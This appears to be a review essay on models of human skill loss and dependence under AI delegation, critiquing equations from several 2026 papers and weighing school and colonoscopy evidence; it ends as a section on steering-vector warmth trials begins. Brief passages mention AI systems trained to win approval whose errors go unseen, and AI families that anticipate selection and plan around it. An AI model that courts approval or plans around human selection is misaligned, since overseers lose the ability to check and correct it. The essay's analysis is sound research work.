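Here u is the share of thinking that people hand to AI, from 0 to 1. A = αuM is the amount of AI-generated content, and S = βA is the resulting contamination of training data. The r terms stand for outside help, such as education for H and careful selection of data for Q. The other letters are positive constants.

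Wu and colleagues describe three regimes. With little offloading, all three variables rise together. With moderate offloading and enough outside help, they settle at an acceptable but fragile level. With heavy offloading, H and Q decline while M settles into a state of low diversity. Wu and colleagues also claim that at a critical value of u, the good equilibrium loses stability and the system moves to the bad one.

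The equations do not produce such a threshold. For any u above zero, they have exactly one equilibrium. It is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away, when its three eigenvalues all have negative real parts. One eigenvalue is −bu. The other two have a negative sum, −fβαu, and a positive product, deαu, so their real parts are also negative. The equilibrium is therefore stable at every level of offloading, as long as all the variables stay positive.

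Changing u moves the equilibrium. With a = b = 1 and no outside help, human ability settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 4 when people hand over 20% of their thinking, 1 at 50% and 0.25 at 80%. This level falls steadily as u rises, with no tipping point. The regime in which everything keeps rising is the slow approach to a high equilibrium. Wu and colleagues place their threshold where the graph of Q against u changes most sharply. But the equilibrium value of Q is a constant plus a multiple of 1/u, so the curve is always steepest at the lowest u plotted, and the "threshold" depends on where the graph begins.

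The equations also lack the loop between people and AI that they are meant to describe. People influence the data and the data influence the models, but neither Q nor M appears in the equation for H, and u is a fixed number. Human ability therefore follows the same path however good or bad the models become. The only loop is between Q and M, and it is corrective, because a more capable model produces more AI-generated content, which lowers data quality and limits the model's capability. Letting u rise as M improves would close the loop through people.

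Wu and colleagues simulated the equations with three sets of constants, one to illustrate each regime, and used no data in the model. They present the work as conceptual and do not claim that it describes society quantitatively. Their list of predictions is more useful. One is that people who rely more on AI will write less varied text, which researchers could test without the equations.

### Selection instead of learning

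AI systems as a group can also change without any of them learning, because some kinds spread and others disappear. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model families of AI systems whose members share weights and infrastructure and can therefore all fail together. Each copy either spends a fraction of its resources on helping people or uses everything to replicate. Helping slows replication in normal times, but after a shared failure people restore some copies, favouring those that helped. Alignment can then work as insurance, and selection can favour families in which some copies help. Suppose a failure occurs in 2% of generations (one generation is a cycle of training and deployment) and helping takes 10% of a copy's resources. If people always recognise the helpful copies and AI systems cannot restore themselves, selection favours a 20% share of helpful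 behaviour. If people recognise them with 95% accuracy, the share is about 15%, and at 85% it is zero. Even with perfect recognition, the share falls to zero once AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

A positive share may still be too small for people to survive, because in this model self-directed AI activity harms human population growth, and the harm increases as AI becomes more abundant. Lo and Zhao list several limits. They assume the effects of AI on human growth instead of deriving them from an economic model, and they mostly let AI behaviour adjust at once to whatever selection favours, although the adjustment could take many human generations. They define alignment by behaviour, so the model leaves out AI systems that anticipate selection and plan around it. The quantities that determine the thresholds are hard to estimate, and Lo and Zhao present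 the thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The insurance argument also assumes that copies in the same family choose independently. If all the copies act alike, a family cannot spread its risk, and selection generally favours either full alignment or none.

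## Delegation and skill with two possible long-run outcomes

Wu and colleagues treated the share of thinking that people hand to AI as a fixed number, and their equations had no tipping point. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*, let that share change with experience. While the AI does tasks better than a person, the person hands over more of them, gets less practice, and so has more reason to hand over the rest. In the long run, the person does either all of the tasks alone or none of them.

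### Two equations

The model follows one person who does many similar tasks, such as homework problems or small bug fixes, and gets feedback on the results. Skill, θ, measures how well the person does the task alone, from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect. Delegation, p, is the share of tasks that they hand to the AI, whose own skill θₐ stays fixed. The loss on a task is the square of the distance from perfection, so that on average

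expected loss = (1 − p)(1 − θ)² + p(1 − θₐ)².

Skill and delegation change at these rates:

rate of θ = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of p = κp(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the skill equation, the learning term (1 − p)(1 − θ) grows with the share of tasks the person does alone and with how much they still have to learn. The forgetting term Δpθ grows with delegation and with how much skill the person has to lose, and Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. In the delegation equation, the bracket is the person's loss minus the AI's, so delegation rises while the AI is better and falls once the person is better. The constant κ sets how fast delegation adapts compared with skill. The factors θ(1 − θ) and p(1 − p) slow all change near 0 and 1 and keep both variables within that range.

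Only the person adapts, so this is not co-adaptation. The person's skill affects how much work goes to the AI, which in turn affects their skill by changing how much they practice. This is positive feedback in the engineering sense, because losing skill leads to more delegation and then further loss, though Huang and Vishnoi call it negative feedback.

The person in the model judges both losses accurately and responds sensibly to them, but considers only present performance. The delegation equation does not include the future value of practice.

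### Fixed and adaptive delegation

If the person always hands over the same share of tasks, skill settles at

θ = (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

from any starting level above 0. With Δ = 2, that is 0.82 at 10% delegation, 0.54 at 30% and 0.33 at 50%. There is one stable level for each share, and someone who cuts back on delegation gets the skill back.

Adaptive delegation produces two attractors. At one, the person has perfect skill and delegates nothing, and at the other they have no skill and delegate everything. Between the two lies a saddle point, an equilibrium that states approach from some directions and leave in others. It is where the person is exactly as good as the AI, so delegation has no reason to change, and where learning balances forgetting:

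θ = θₐ, p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

The starting points that lead exactly to the saddle form the curved border between the two basins of attraction. People who start with delegation above the border lose the skill, and those who start below it eventually master the task. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the border rises with skill, so beginners lose the skill at lower levels of delegation than more skilled people do. With their default settings, a person who starts with a skill of 0.2 loses it if their initial delegation is just over 7%.

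The early decisions that Huang and Vishnoi call "effectively irreversible" are so only while the person keeps following the delegation rule. If a teacher or employer took the AI away, skill would recover, though slowly if it had fallen very low, partly because the factor θ(1 − θ) makes learning slow near zero. In the model, raising skill from 0.01 to 0.5 by practising alone takes over seven times as long as raising it from 0.4 to 0.5.

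### A learner who seems to be doing well

In the default case, AI skill is 0.5, decay Δ is 2 and speed κ is 3, which puts the saddle at θ = 0.5 and p = 1/3. Take a learner who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of tasks. The border at this skill is at about 24%, so the learner is in the low-skill basin. Solving the equations numerically gives the following course, in the model's own units of time:

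| Time | Skill | Delegation | Expected loss | Loss of an equal learner who never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 30% | 0.327 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 41% | 0.293 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 65% | 0.311 | 0.042 |
| Long run | 0 | 100% | 0.250 | 0 |

At first, the learner gets better at the task and delegates more. Skill peaks at about 0.43 and then declines, because rising delegation leaves too little practice. The expected loss never returns to its starting value, so a learner who compares current results with first-day results sees only improvement. The harm is visible only in comparison with someone who learned without AI, who pulls ahead early, at about time 0.3.

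If this learner had kept delegation at 30%, its skill would have settled at 0.54, above the AI's. The low-skill outcome therefore comes from the feedback loop, not the initial amount of help.

The outcome also depends on how quickly delegation adapts. If it adapted six times more slowly, the border at a skill of 0.4 would be at about 31%, and the same learner would overtake the AI before delegating too much. Fast adaptation helps people who are already better than the AI, because they stop using it sooner.

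Huang and Vishnoi conclude that the central mechanism is stability, not bad incentives, which is true in the narrow sense that both equations depend on performance on the same task. But the learner is short-sighted, much like an AI that maximises only the next reward, because it gives up a long-run improvement of 0.25 per task for an initial saving of 0.033. In *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026), even a decision-maker who anticipates the loss of skill can still rationally choose a level of AI use that leads to it.

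### Why a better AI enlarges the low-skill basin

Delegation stops growing only when the person overtakes the AI, and a better AI is harder to overtake. A better AI also widens the gap between the two losses, so delegation grows faster and practice shrinks sooner. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising θₐ lowers the border between the two basins at every level of skill. Any given starting point with some delegation falls in the low-skill basin if the AI is good enough.

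The table shows the results for Δ = 2. The second column gives the border for a person who is exactly as skilled as the AI. The last column gives the time an unaided learner needs to get from 0.4 to the AI's level, as a multiple of the time needed to reach 0.5.

| AI skill | Border for an equally skilled person | Loss under full delegation | Time to match the AI without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.25 | 1 |
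| 0.8 | 11% | 0.04 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 0.0025 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 0.0001 | 140 |

A better AI thus makes the loss of skill more likely but the loss of output smaller. It also postpones the point at which a learner who delegates starts to do worse than one who never used the AI. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this point always comes if the AI is imperfect and the learner starts below its level, and that it comes no later than when the unaided learner matches the AI. With an AI at 0.99, that could be after the end of a career.

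The person using the AI can also lose the advantage more than once. In the example with a starting skill of 0.4, the time at which they fall behind for good jumps from about 1.5 to about 4 as AI skill reaches 0.78. Above that level, they fall behind, get ahead again after delegating nearly everything, and later fall behind permanently.

### When the AI is better than the person can become

If the AI is perfect, the bracketed term in the delegation equation is positive for anyone who is less than perfect, so anyone who delegates at all ends up delegating everything. Their skill disappears, but the loss is zero, the same as after a lifetime of practice.

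The theorem about long-run losses also assumes that people can reach perfection by practising. If the best human experts stop improving at 0.9 and the AI is at 0.95, the expert's loss is 0.01 and the AI's is 0.0025, so full delegation gives better results permanently. As AI systems overtake experts on more tasks, this case becomes more relevant than the default one, in which people who practise eventually outperform the AI.

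In this case the person loses independence, the ability to check the AI, and a fallback for when it fails. The loss function includes none of these. Dependence here means doing worse without the AI. If the AI disappeared after the learner in the default case had delegated everything, the loss would jump from 0.25 to 1, far above the learner's initial 0.36. With a perfect AI, it would jump from 0 to 1.

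In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) model the reserve of human skill by separating an AI's capability, how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, how often it works. They give the example of Waymo's driverless cars, which crash less often than human drivers but call a remote specialist when the road is ambiguous. In the model, a firm can keep workers involved even though this lowers output today, because it may need their skill when the AI fails. As reliability rises, the firm needs that skill less often, but workers learn best alongside a system that mostly works and occasionally fails, so their involvement can be highest at intermediate reliability.

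Keeping a skill in reserve can take a lot of practice. Under the default decay, a person who wanted to keep their skill at 0.9 would have to do about 95% of the tasks alone. If the AI were perfect but unavailable for one task in 50, full delegation would lead to an average loss of about 0.02. Practising on 95% of the live tasks would reduce this only to about 0.01, and the model has no drills or simulations in which people could practise with less loss. However, the average is a poor guide if the rare failures are disasters. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) includes a separate penalty for catastrophic tool failure in a population model where people either rely on a tool or learn to do without it. That model also has two stable states, with nearly everyone relying on the tool or nearly everyone competent.

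Oversight could fade even while the AI is available. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) study a single decision about how much to delegate and how carefully to check the result in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, small differences in the ability to check lead to sharply different behaviour, and some workers rationally delegate too much and check too little from their institution's point of view. If checking needs the same skill as doing the task, the loss of skill in the long-run model would push more people into this group. Neither model includes this link, which matters most when an AI's errors are hard to see or when the AI has been trained to win approval.

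### Changing the assumptions

Huang and Vishnoi test several other versions of their equations, most of them by simulation, and the two basins survive in all of them.

Uneven ability changes very little. An AI that does 80% of tasks perfectly and fails completely on the rest has an average skill of 0.8, but its expected loss is 0.2, the same as a steady AI with a skill of 0.55. Putting 0.55 into the original equations gives the correct border between the two long-run outcomes. Compared with a steady AI at 0.8, the uneven AI protects human skill because its failures make delegation less attractive.

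This protection disappears if people don't notice the failures. When a person misjudges the AI, the delegation equation uses the AI's perceived skill instead of its true skill. If the AI's skill is 0.5 but the person believes it is 0.8, they keep delegating more as long as their own skill is below 0.8, even when they do the task better than the AI. The low-skill basin grows when people overestimate the AI and shrinks when they underestimate it.

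People may also learn from the AI's work. Huang and Vishnoi add a pull of strength β towards the AI's level, which raises skill under full delegation from 0 to

βθₐ/(β + Δ).

With β = Δ = 2 and an AI skill level of 0.5, the person's skill ends at 0.25. However strong the pull toward the AI's level, it cannot raise a person above that level, and it lowers the skill of anyone who is already above it. This describes copying finished answers better than it describes coaching, since a good coach can help people surpass the coach's own level.

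Other versions produce the same pattern:

- Random errors in how the person compares their own performance with the AI's blur the border, but the change in the odds across it is still sharp.
- With two skills that decay at different rates, the border becomes a surface.
- If the AI keeps improving, the border moves down, and someone who started on the safe side can find themselves on the other.
- If the AI's results depend partly on the user's skill, low-skill learners get less from it and can safely start with more delegation, while the border for skilled users can fall.

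All these variations assume that people delegate more when the AI is currently better and lose skill when they delegate. They show that the result doesn't depend on fine details, but they don't show that people behave this way.

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, show that the loss of skill alone does not guarantee two outcomes. In their model, people either work alone or use AI, and tend to copy whoever earns more. Working alone pays in proportion to the person's skill. AI work pays a fixed benefit minus a crowding cost, because the outputs of many AI users resemble one another and lose originality. For some range of AI benefits, two stable states exist if

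b(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c > 8m.

Here b is the value of full skill, η the skill that remains after long AI use, c the strength of crowding and m the rate at which people switch at random. The ratio ρ compares how fast skills change with how often people change their way of working.

If people rarely switch, those who work alone stay skilled and continue to earn well, which weakens the incentive to use AI. When they leave out these individual differences, Frigerio and colleagues find two stable states for AI benefits from 0.33 to 0.92, where full skill is worth 1. With ρ at about 1, the range shrinks to 0.79 to 0.96. But higher values of ρ also create inequality, dividing the population into highly skilled people and people who can do little without AI.

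Preserving skill during AI use can remove the second state. With the default crowding and random switching, this happens once AI users keep about 73% of full skill when ρ is close to 0, or 47% when ρ is 1. Making AI outputs more diverse reduces crowding, but it also lets widespread AI use persist when the benefit of AI later falls. In one example, it persists until the benefit drops to 0.65 instead of 0.79.

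Retained skill also helps in the general version of Huang and Vishnoi's model, where skill never decays below a floor. Raising the floor from 0 to 0.3 in the default case moves the saddle from 33% delegation to 56%. But the low-skill attractor remains as long as the floor is below the AI's skill, because the model has no effect like crowding to limit delegation.

### Moving the border

Huang and Vishnoi propose three interventions, which have very different effects on the learner who starts at a skill of 0.4 and 30% delegation.

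One option is to react more strongly to evidence that the AI is worse, for example by cutting delegation twice as fast. This enlarges the high-skill basin only for people who are already better than the AI. Other people never see such evidence before crossing the basin's border, so for this learner the basin stays at 24%.

Another option is to add a penalty λ to each delegated task to represent the future value of practice. A penalty of 0.05, a fifth of the AI's own loss, raises the border at a skill of 0.4 to about 32%, enough to keep the learner out of the low-skill outcome. The penalty could also account for resilience or oversight. Unlike the original rule, it leaves a high-skill basin even when the AI is perfect. Someone still has to decide how much the preserved skill is worth, and with a perfect AI, the penalty means accepting more errors while people practise.

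A teacher can also penalise AI-generated work. In this version, detected work receives a loss of 1 − θₐ instead of (1 − θₐ)². For an AI at 0.5, catching 20% of such work has the same effect as the cost of 0.05. The penalty shrinks as the AI improves beyond 0.5 and is zero for a perfect AI, so a school would need a penalty that doesn't depend on the quality of the answer.

Delaying access would also work. If the learner practised alone until reaching a skill of 0.6, the border would be at about 43% delegation, so starting at 30% would be safe.

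### Predictions that could fail

Huang and Vishnoi make three predictions that researchers could test with records of repeated tasks:

- People above the estimated border move towards more delegation and less independent skill, while people below it delegate less and keep improving.
- Near the border, small changes such as delayed access or required practice alter where some people end up.
- A more capable AI lowers the border, so the same starting point becomes more likely to lead to the loss of skill.

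They also say it would count against the model if the side of the border a person starts on did not predict their later unaided performance, if early reliance had no effect on later skill among people with the same initial skill, or if the border did not move as predicted when the AI changed.

Testing the first prediction requires a long study, because skill can rise for a while even above the border, as it did in the worked example. It also requires people to do regular, randomly chosen tasks without AI. Otherwise, they may keep the tasks they find easy and hand over the rest, so their results would overstate their skill. Huang and Vishnoi show how to estimate the border from such data, but their example uses invented numbers.

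Researchers could test the feedback loop more directly by letting one group choose how much to delegate and holding another at the first group's initial share. In the default case with 30% delegation, the fixed group should end with a skill of 0.54 and the free group with none. If both groups ended with about the same skill, adaptive delegation would not be causing the loss, even if AI use had lowered skill in both.

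## Fitting models of skill loss to evidence

Huang and Vishnoi used invented numbers to show how researchers could find the boundary between gaining and losing a skill. There are few real measurements of how well people perform without AI after they have used it. Two prominent sets come from mathematics lessons in Turkey and colonoscopy in Poland, and modellers have since tried to fit equations to both.

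### Slower learning in a school trial

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students. As Knowledge at Wharton describes it, one group practised mathematics with an interface similar to ChatGPT. A second group used a tutor version, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a control group practised without AI. All three then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the control group:

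| Group | Practice problems solved | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% more | about the same |

Because the versions were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the ordinary chatbot caused the lower scores. But as Dolan (2026) explains in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the 17% is a gap between these students and peers who never had the AI. It need not mean that anyone got worse. If all the students could answer 20% of the questions before practising, and the control group then reached 40% and the chatbot group 33%, the chatbot group would score about 17% lower than the control group but would still have improved. The trial therefore shows that the chatbot group learned less, which is different from forgetting.

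Tests given soon after practice also can't show whether the gap later closes or grows. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the length of an intervention made no significant difference to its effect on learning. This doesn't support the idea that harm builds over time, but comparing short studies with long ones is a poor substitute for following the same students.

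### Detection rates in colonoscopy

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The doctors already had the skill, as each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies without AI in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. This share fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI arrived to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards. The 95% interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

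The study had no comparison group of doctors who never had the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. It is harder to rule out that doctors found less because they were busier. The study counted 795 colonoscopies before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards (648 without AI and 734 with it), in periods of similar length.

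The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy stayed the same, at about 0.06, so the doctors were probably missing less serious growths.

The study also measured the doctors' work without AI while they were still using it on other days. According to Scientific American, the researchers suggest that continuous use can make clinicians less motivated and less focused when they work without AI. That effect could disappear within days of removing the AI, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

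A Norwegian trial did remove the AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

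Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12), which excludes a lasting fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. For the inexperienced doctors, the apparent gain disappeared after adjustment for which doctor did each colonoscopy (odds ratio 1.03).

The two studies can both be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once the AI is gone. Their measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so they could have missed a loss confined to the smallest growths. Their experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so these doctors may never have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but doctors can improve for many other reasons in three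 years.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting the harms to reasoning are. That conclusion seems right to methodologists and modellers only if they separate the measured loss of skill from what equations add to it.

### Two equations and a threshold at 0.85

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that human skill collapses abruptly once AI capability passes a threshold. They track human capability H and delegation D, both from 0 to 1:

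rate of H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

rate of D = D(1 − D) · [γ(K − H) + δD]

As in Huang and Vishnoi's two-outcome model, people learn from the tasks they do themselves, forget when they delegate, and delegate more while the AI is better. K is the AI's capability. The term δD adds social pressure, so people delegate more when others do. The small number ε lets people relearn a skill they have lost completely.

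Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of K. Average human capability stayed above 0.8 for K below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at K = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply as K increases.

This threshold depends on where people start. The simulated people begin with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of tasks, so an AI at 0.85 is only just better than they are. With the paper's baseline values (γ = δ = 0.5) and K = 0.90, the bracket in the delegation equation is

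0.5 × (0.90 − 0.80) + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10,

so delegation rises. For people who start at 0.95 and delegate 2%, it is

0.5 × (0.90 − 0.95) + 0.5 × 0.02 = −0.015,

so delegation falls and they keep their skill, with the same AI. Park and colleagues varied five parameters to check the threshold and found it between about 0.82 and 0.92, but starting capability was not one of the five.

The equations also have no stable state at 0.594. Their only attractors are full capability with no delegation and no capability with full delegation. The average presumably combines people moving toward opposite ends, some of whom have not yet arrived, and also reflects the AI failures that the simulation adds in 5% of steps. Park and colleagues also set the AI's "scope", the share of tasks it can do, at 0.7. They report that a broader scope lowers the threshold, but scope does not appear in either equation or in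 their description of the simulation's steps.

To apply the threshold to real systems, Park and colleagues divide an AI's scores on four tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 gets 0.86 and GPT-4.1 gets 0.96. But H is a person's share of full competence, not a ratio of test scores. A system can match experts on a bar exam without matching them at legal work, so 0.86 on one scale cannot be compared with 0.85 on the other.

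### What the fits test

Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate β to results from four fields, using

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time.

| Field | Decline entered | Time | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Navigation with GPS | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying with autopilot | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

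Each row uses one number to find one unknown, so the fit is always perfect. If detection in Poland had fallen by 5% or 60%, the formula would have fitted equally well with a different β. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates leave no data for testing the model.

Several of the declines are also doubtful. The 17% is the gap between classmates, which the formula treats as forgetting. The 30% comes from a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory, which does not measure the size of a decline. The 38% is the share of pilots who failed certain tasks, which Park and colleagues treat as a 38% loss of capability in the average pilot.

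The formula leaves out learning, and adding it back worsens the fit. Park and colleagues set the learning rate α to 1 for these calibrations. After AI was introduced, doctors used it in about 53% of the Polish colonoscopies. If they kept learning at that rate from the other 47%, the full equation predicts that their capability would settle only about 4% below its full level, far short of the 21% decline it is supposed to reproduce. The threshold simulations use different values, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, so the field data do not determine where the threshold falls.

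The larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds. With three shared parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation (R² = 0.946) in 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. But this fit uses only the first equation. Park and colleagues use each country's internet adoption as the measure of delegation, so Sweden, with 97% of people online in 2022, counts as delegating 97% of its mathematics. The fitted model lets internet use affect scores but not the reverse, so the feedback loop remains untested. The first equation also does not include K, so the fit provides no evidence about a threshold at 0.85.

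The high R² is less impressive than it looks, because much of the variation is probably between countries that scored differently from the start. Three shared parameters cannot explain those differences, so the model also needs a starting score for each country. Park and colleagues do not count these 15 scores as parameters, although they do count the 15 country intercepts of a rival exponential-decline model. This affects their comparison by BIC, which penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. They report a BIC of 521 for their model, 547 for exponential decline and 541 for a separate straight line per country. Counting the starting scores would add 15 × ln 102, or about 69, to their model's BIC, raising it to about 590 and moving the model from first place to last.

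Other causes could also explain the decline. The average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018 and 472 in 2022, so more than half of the fall came in the four years that included pandemic school closures. ChatGPT was not released until November 2022, so these data provide little evidence about generative AI.

### Why a falling curve cannot show permanent loss

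Suppose a skill falls from 100 to 79 over 12 weeks of AI use. One model predicts that it would return to 100 within a month of removing the AI, while another predicts that it would stay at 79 forever. Both fit the 12 weeks equally well because their predictions differ only after that period. The PISA scores cannot distinguish the two models either, because no country in the data gave up the internet.

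Park and colleagues derive the irreversibility of skill loss from their equations. In their model, learning is slow when capability is near zero. They estimate that someone starting from zero without the AI would need about 2,000 time steps to reach a capability of 0.5. They write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries to recover.

Park and colleagues' own equation gives about 92 steps. The figure of 2,000 is 1/(αε), which assumes that learning stays as slow as it is at zero capability, but in the model learning speeds up as capability grows. Elsewhere, their paper reports a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which matches the time needed to get from 0.01 to 0.5. Falling from 0.5 to 0.01 under full delegation takes about 130 steps, so recovery in this model is faster than loss.

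The PISA fit gives a similar result. The size of the fitted rates suggests that its time unit is a year. If so, the equation predicts that without the technology, average scores would return from 472 to 500 in about 11 years, compared with the 19 years they took to fall.

The equations do support the trap in Huang and Vishnoi's model, which lasts only while people are free to keep delegating. In the simulations at K = 0.90, making people do 20% of tasks themselves raised average capability from 0.159 to 0.305. Park and colleagues describe this as preserving 92% more capability, though 0.305 is still low.

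The paper acknowledges that the evidence does not support the model's threshold or its two stable states, and that the threshold is a hypothesis until longer studies test it. It also says that the evidence supports the model's decay rates, which is generous given how those rates were obtained.

### A model that allows improvement

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, do not build decline into their equations. They separate fluid intelligence F, the ability to reason about new problems, from crystallised intelligence C, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired:

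rate of F = μ₁ + a·F + b·C

rate of C = μ₂ + c·F + d·C

Without AI, a and d are negative, so each ability tends to fade, while b and c are positive, so each supports the other. On an IQ-style scale with an average of 100, the two abilities settle at 87.7 and 104.5. These values represent ordinary ageing up to about 60.

AI changes a, b, c and d by amounts that grow with R, the ratio of AI capability to human ability. Each change is R⁴/(1 + R⁴) of its maximum, which is 8% at R = 0.54 and 50% at R = 1. Jolakoski and colleagues calculate 0.54 for a frontier model from a 2025 benchmark, so current systems would probably score higher. They assume that AI capability adjusts almost at once to a ceiling set partly by human abilities, so people and AI affect each other in a feedback loop.

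Whether people gain or lose depends on the signs and sizes of the changes. Suppose that, at full strength, AI makes fluid intelligence fade 50% faster but also increases its contribution to knowledge. The outcome depends on how large that increase is:

| Increase in the contribution to knowledge, at full strength | Change in fluid intelligence | Change in crystallised intelligence |
|---|---|---|
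| 25% | −5.8 | −4.1 |
| 70% | −2.1 | +3.4 |
| 120% | +2.3 | +12.2 |

In the last row, people gain enough knowledge to outweigh the direct harm to their reasoning. Nobody has measured these effects, so the model does not predict which row is realistic.

A sudden loss occurs only if AI severely weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. In the main example, AI's effect at full strength would be one and a half times the original contribution, enough to reverse it. As the AI improves, human abilities fall, which raises R and strengthens the harmful effect. At a critical point, the stable state disappears, but only after a very large gradual decline that leaves the two abilities at about 51 and 33. The critical point also depends on how much of a person's knowledge is maintained by influences other than fluid reasoning, which the ageing data do not show.

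Oscillation requires stranger conditions, in which AI makes accumulated knowledge harm reasoning and also makes reasoning reinforce itself. The two abilities then rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle, with fluid intelligence ranging from 8.6 to 42.6. Even the top of that range is almost four standard deviations below average. Jolakoski and colleagues found no cycles in an earlier search that they restricted to smaller AI effects and to scores between 40 and 140.

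This model also implies that both abilities would recover if the AI disappeared. The four coefficients would return to their original values, and the abilities would move back towards 87.7 and 104.5 from any starting point. The slowest-closing part of the gap would halve about every 14 years. Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline a modelling hypothesis and an open empirical question, and know of no multi-year record that could settle it. Their model has no variable for delegation, so the AI has the same effect on someone who never uses it as on someone who uses it all day.

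### Data that would separate the possibilities

The first requirement is regular testing without AI. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose such tests and a simple measure, the change in unaided performance divided by the time between tests. They count zero or above as a good sign. But that is not enough, because a student can improve and still fall behind classmates, as the school trial shows. An older person's score may also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. The measure therefore needs a comparison group that doesn't use AI.

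The second is a range of AI capability or access, with people of similar starting skill randomly assigned to each level. If skill decays without a threshold, groups with more capable AI or more access to it should do somewhat worse, and people within each group should stay fairly close in skill. If there is a threshold, people who start near it should separate over time into those who keep the skill and those who lose it.

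Colonoscopy is poorly suited to finding such a split. Pedersen and colleagues report that three of their six experienced doctors got better and three got worse. But with 100 colonoscopies per phase and a true detection rate of 30%, a doctor whose skill never changed would show a difference of more than six points between phases by chance about a third of the time. Programming or mathematics exercises, which people can do many times a week, would give more precise results for each person.

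The third is to remove the AI and keep testing, then give it back:

| Possibility | After removing the AI | After giving it back |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, reversible decay | Skill returns | Everyone declines again |
| Threshold, with recovery | Skill returns | Those who have relearned enough keep the skill |
| Lasting loss | Skill stays below that of the comparison group despite practice | The gap remains |

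One follow-up test would not be enough to distinguish slow relearning from permanent loss. In the model of Park and colleagues, getting from 0.01 to 0.10 takes about 36 steps, nearly half the time needed to reach 0.5, so a single test during that period could miss the recovery.

A first version could combine the designs of the two colonoscopy studies. Doctors would alternate between days with and without AI for several months, as in Poland, and then work without it for several more, as in Norway. Centres that had not yet introduced AI would be the comparison group, and every centre would count small adenomas as well as large ones.

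## Attachment to an AI companion in controlled trials

A person can also become dependent on an AI without losing any skill. Emotional dependence means feeling distress when the AI is unavailable. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) distinguishes it from problematic use, which is compulsive and harms the user. A widower who chats with an assistant for ten minutes every evening, and would grieve if the service closed, is emotionally dependent on it without using it compulsively.

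A feedback loop could deepen this dependence. As users become attached, they might write more affectionately, and the assistant might answer more warmly, which might make them more attached. To measure how much the AI contributes, researchers have to set its warmth and keep it constant whatever the user does.

### Setting the strength of an AI's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did this with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in many successive layers. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

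steered activations = ordinary activations + λ × vector.

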